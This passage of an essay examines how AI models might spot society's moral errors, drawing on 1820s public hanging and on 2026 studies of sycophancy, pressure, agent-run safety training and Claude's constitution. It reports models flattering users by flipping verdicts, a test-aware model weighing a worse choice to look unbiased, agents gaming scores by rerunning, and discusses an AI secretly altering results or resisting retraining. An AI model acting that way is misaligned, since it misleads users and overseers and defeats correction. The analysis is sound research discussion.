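These procedures all start with a practice that somebody has chosen to examine. In an informal experiment, models themselves had to name present-day taboos that might deserve moral questioning. The prompt gave the example of Casimir Liszinski, a Polish nobleman executed for atheism in 1689. It limited answers to taboos on what people say, not what they do, and excluded any belief that a large group openly holds.

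The experimenter ran the prompt ten times on each of five models, three from Anthropic and two from OpenAI, and sorted the answers into genuine taboos, false positives and repeats. The sorting was subjective and relied partly on whether the experimenter would feel uncomfortable posting the forbidden statement on social media. The experimenter noted that people also wouldn't want to post an obvious falsehood, such as 1 + 1 = 4.

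The models often named real taboos, despite training meant to keep them harmless by current standards. GPT-4o did worst, but ten runs are too few to rank the models, and all of them are now old. Some answers may have come from published lists of taboos. An earlier version of the prompt led one model to claim that it is taboo to say a relationship with a person can be deeper than one with a dog.

In 1820 this test would have missed public hanging, because people could criticise it openly. But it might have detected the reluctance to express pity for murderers, which was still evident in Dickens's letters and the 1868 debate. So it may be worth asking models which reasons people avoid giving, as well as which conclusions they avoid stating.

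Naming a taboo is only a start, since many taboos exist for good reasons. Many errors also involve subjects that aren't taboo. Victorians were free to discuss slow strangulation, for example, but few were interested.

### When the user disagrees

A model that has found a fault in someone's moral view may still not tell them. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) compares seven models on posts from a forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Each model judged each post independently and also replied to its writer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its verdict in the writer's favour least often, but it still cleared 27.7 percent of the writers it had independently judged to be in the wrong. It never changed a verdict in the other direction.

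Some models' written reasoning shows how this happens. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026) reports cases in which a model treated the user's opinion as the authority on a moral question and stopped reasoning about it independently. Other models suspected they were being tested, and one wondered whether to save three people instead of ten to prove that it was not biased.

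A model also needs to tell good objections from bad ones. Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, put pressure on nine models by telling them that experts or most people favoured a certain answer. On factual questions, the models corrected a wrong answer under helpful pressure 40 percent of the time, and abandoned a right one under misleading pressure 32 percent of the time. On moral questions, both figures were 37 percent. Kim and Flanigan conclude that models cannot tell whether pressure is pushing them towards a better or worse moral answer.

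The data support a weaker conclusion. Before any pressure, the models chose the "right" moral answer from two options only 50.3 percent of the time. If their first answers were no better than chance, pressure towards the "right" answer and pressure away from it would affect them equally, and the two rates would be the same whatever their moral judgement was like. The models were also fairly old.

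In *Beyond Sycophancy*, Wang and Koch (2026) avoided this problem by using 78 dilemmas without official answers. Eight models, including GPT-5.4, rated their opinion on a seven-point scale and then read an argument for a different position. When that position was one or two points away, they moved 30 to 50 percent of the distance towards it. When it was four or more points away, they moved only 7 to 24 percent. Differences in the arguments' persuasiveness explained little of this gap.

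In 1820, a model like that might have accepted an argument against beheading corpses but resisted an equally good one against the death penalty. This is a sensible defence against manipulation, but it makes large errors harder to correct than small ones.

Wang and Koch also had a model discuss the dilemmas with three other copies of itself. The more capable models kept their original views when a majority disagreed, but changed them when all three copies did. One became more confident in its original view when a single copy agreed with it. This is another reason to include dissenters, though a discussion between copies of one model is a poor substitute for a society.

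### Known failures and unnamed errors

Researchers can measure sycophancy, so they can train models to do less of it. Chen and colleagues gave this work to AI agents. They chose ten known failures, including sycophancy, deception and social bias, and had five agents work on each for up to 48 hours. An agent would propose a training method, apply it to a small model for about half an hour, and receive a score for each test:

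share of the gap closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

A model that went from 60 to 80 percent on a test would have closed half the gap to 100 percent. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares over three to five tests. This mean falls to zero if the score on even one test doesn't improve.

The best methods reduced all ten failures and also worked on a test the agents had never seen. For seven of the failures, 28 experienced researchers submitted ideas, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. The comparison is not quite fair because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a result. The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by rerunning the same method to get a higher score by chance.

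All of this depends on having a test because, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, the agents have nothing to improve if nobody has measured a failure. They suggest training a model on the failures of earlier AI systems to predict how the next ones will fail. Someone could try the same with the moral errors of past societies, but would first have to decide which changes in their values were corrections.

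A test also reflects the moral judgement of whoever wrote it. English developers in 1820 might have listed sympathy for felons among their ten failures, and the agents would then have had a good chance of training that sympathy away in two days.

Looking for an error that nobody has named is more like judging research, where there is no score to raise. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) gave models 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asked which proposal in each pair experienced researchers had preferred. The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose correctly 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing and an estimated 77 percent for human researchers. Almost all the models scored close to chance, and with so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten points either way.

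The researchers themselves found the task hard. Their agreement was only 53 percent at first, and rose to 68 percent after they discussed their differences and Baig and colleagues kept only the confident judgements. Here too, a model would lose marks for noticing a flaw that all the researchers had missed. *TASTE* does not test moral judgement, so its results are weak evidence about it. But they give no reason to expect agents that are good at reducing known failures to be equally good at finding unknown ones.

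### From recognising an error to acting on it

A juror in 1820 who thought it wrong to hang a thief could argue with the other jurors, refuse to convict, or lie about the value of the stolen goods. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which Anthropic uses to train its Claude models, likewise lets a model object strongly through legitimate channels and decline to take part in something it finds abhorrent. But it forbids the model to lie, sabotage its work, or resist when Anthropic tries to stop or retrain it.

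The constitution gives human oversight priority over the model's other ethical judgements. Askell and Carlsmith, who wrote most of it, explain that training is imperfect, so a model may have flawed values without knowing it.

| | Model accepts oversight | Model resists oversight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Good values | Very little lost | Probably no catastrophe, but only by luck |
| Bad values | People can prevent disasters | Possible catastrophe |

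One objection is that "very little lost" assumes the overseers don't share everyone else's mistake. A model advising the Home Office in 1820 could have told ministers that public hanging was based on a guess, and refused to help arrange one. The hangings would have continued, as they did for another 48 years. Askell and Carlsmith accept that deference could lead to some loss and that their whole approach may be wrong. If Williams is right about how common serious moral errors are, the loss could be large.

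Other parts of the constitution could also keep Claude from reporting a moral error it has found. By default, Claude should not volunteer opinions on political questions, and it should present several perspectives where there is no moral consensus. But there usually is a consensus behind an error that nobody has noticed, so the rule about presenting several perspectives would not apply. Claude is also meant to avoid irreversible actions and to prefer conventional behaviour, and these two kinds of caution can conflict. In 1820, avoiding irreversible actions would have favoured reprieving a condemned prisoner, while following convention would have favoured hanging him.

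A model that thinks it has found an error in its values may be mistaken, because every procedure for finding errors can fail. A model that learned from the speeches of 1868, for example, might conclude that public executions were wrong mainly because poor people enjoyed themselves in the street. Askell and Carlsmith add that a model often sees only part of a situation, that people may be deceiving it, and that it can repeat one mistake across many conversations. Feeling certain doesn't rule out error, since the mob that killed Jesse Washington was also sure that the law had got the punishment wrong.

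The jurors are a harder case for the constitution, because their lies saved lives and most people now admire them. But the lies also falsified the court's records, which listed a theft of thirty-nine shillings' worth of silver and left out that the jurors thought the law too harsh. If a model secretly corrected what it thought was an error, its developers could not tell the correction from a malfunction, and might train the next model on the altered results. If the model refused openly, other people could examine its reason.

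Anthropic promises in the constitution to try to develop ways for Claude to report disagreement. These reports will help correct a shared error only if the people who read them can change the training, and if they check the model's reasons even when its conclusion seems absurd.
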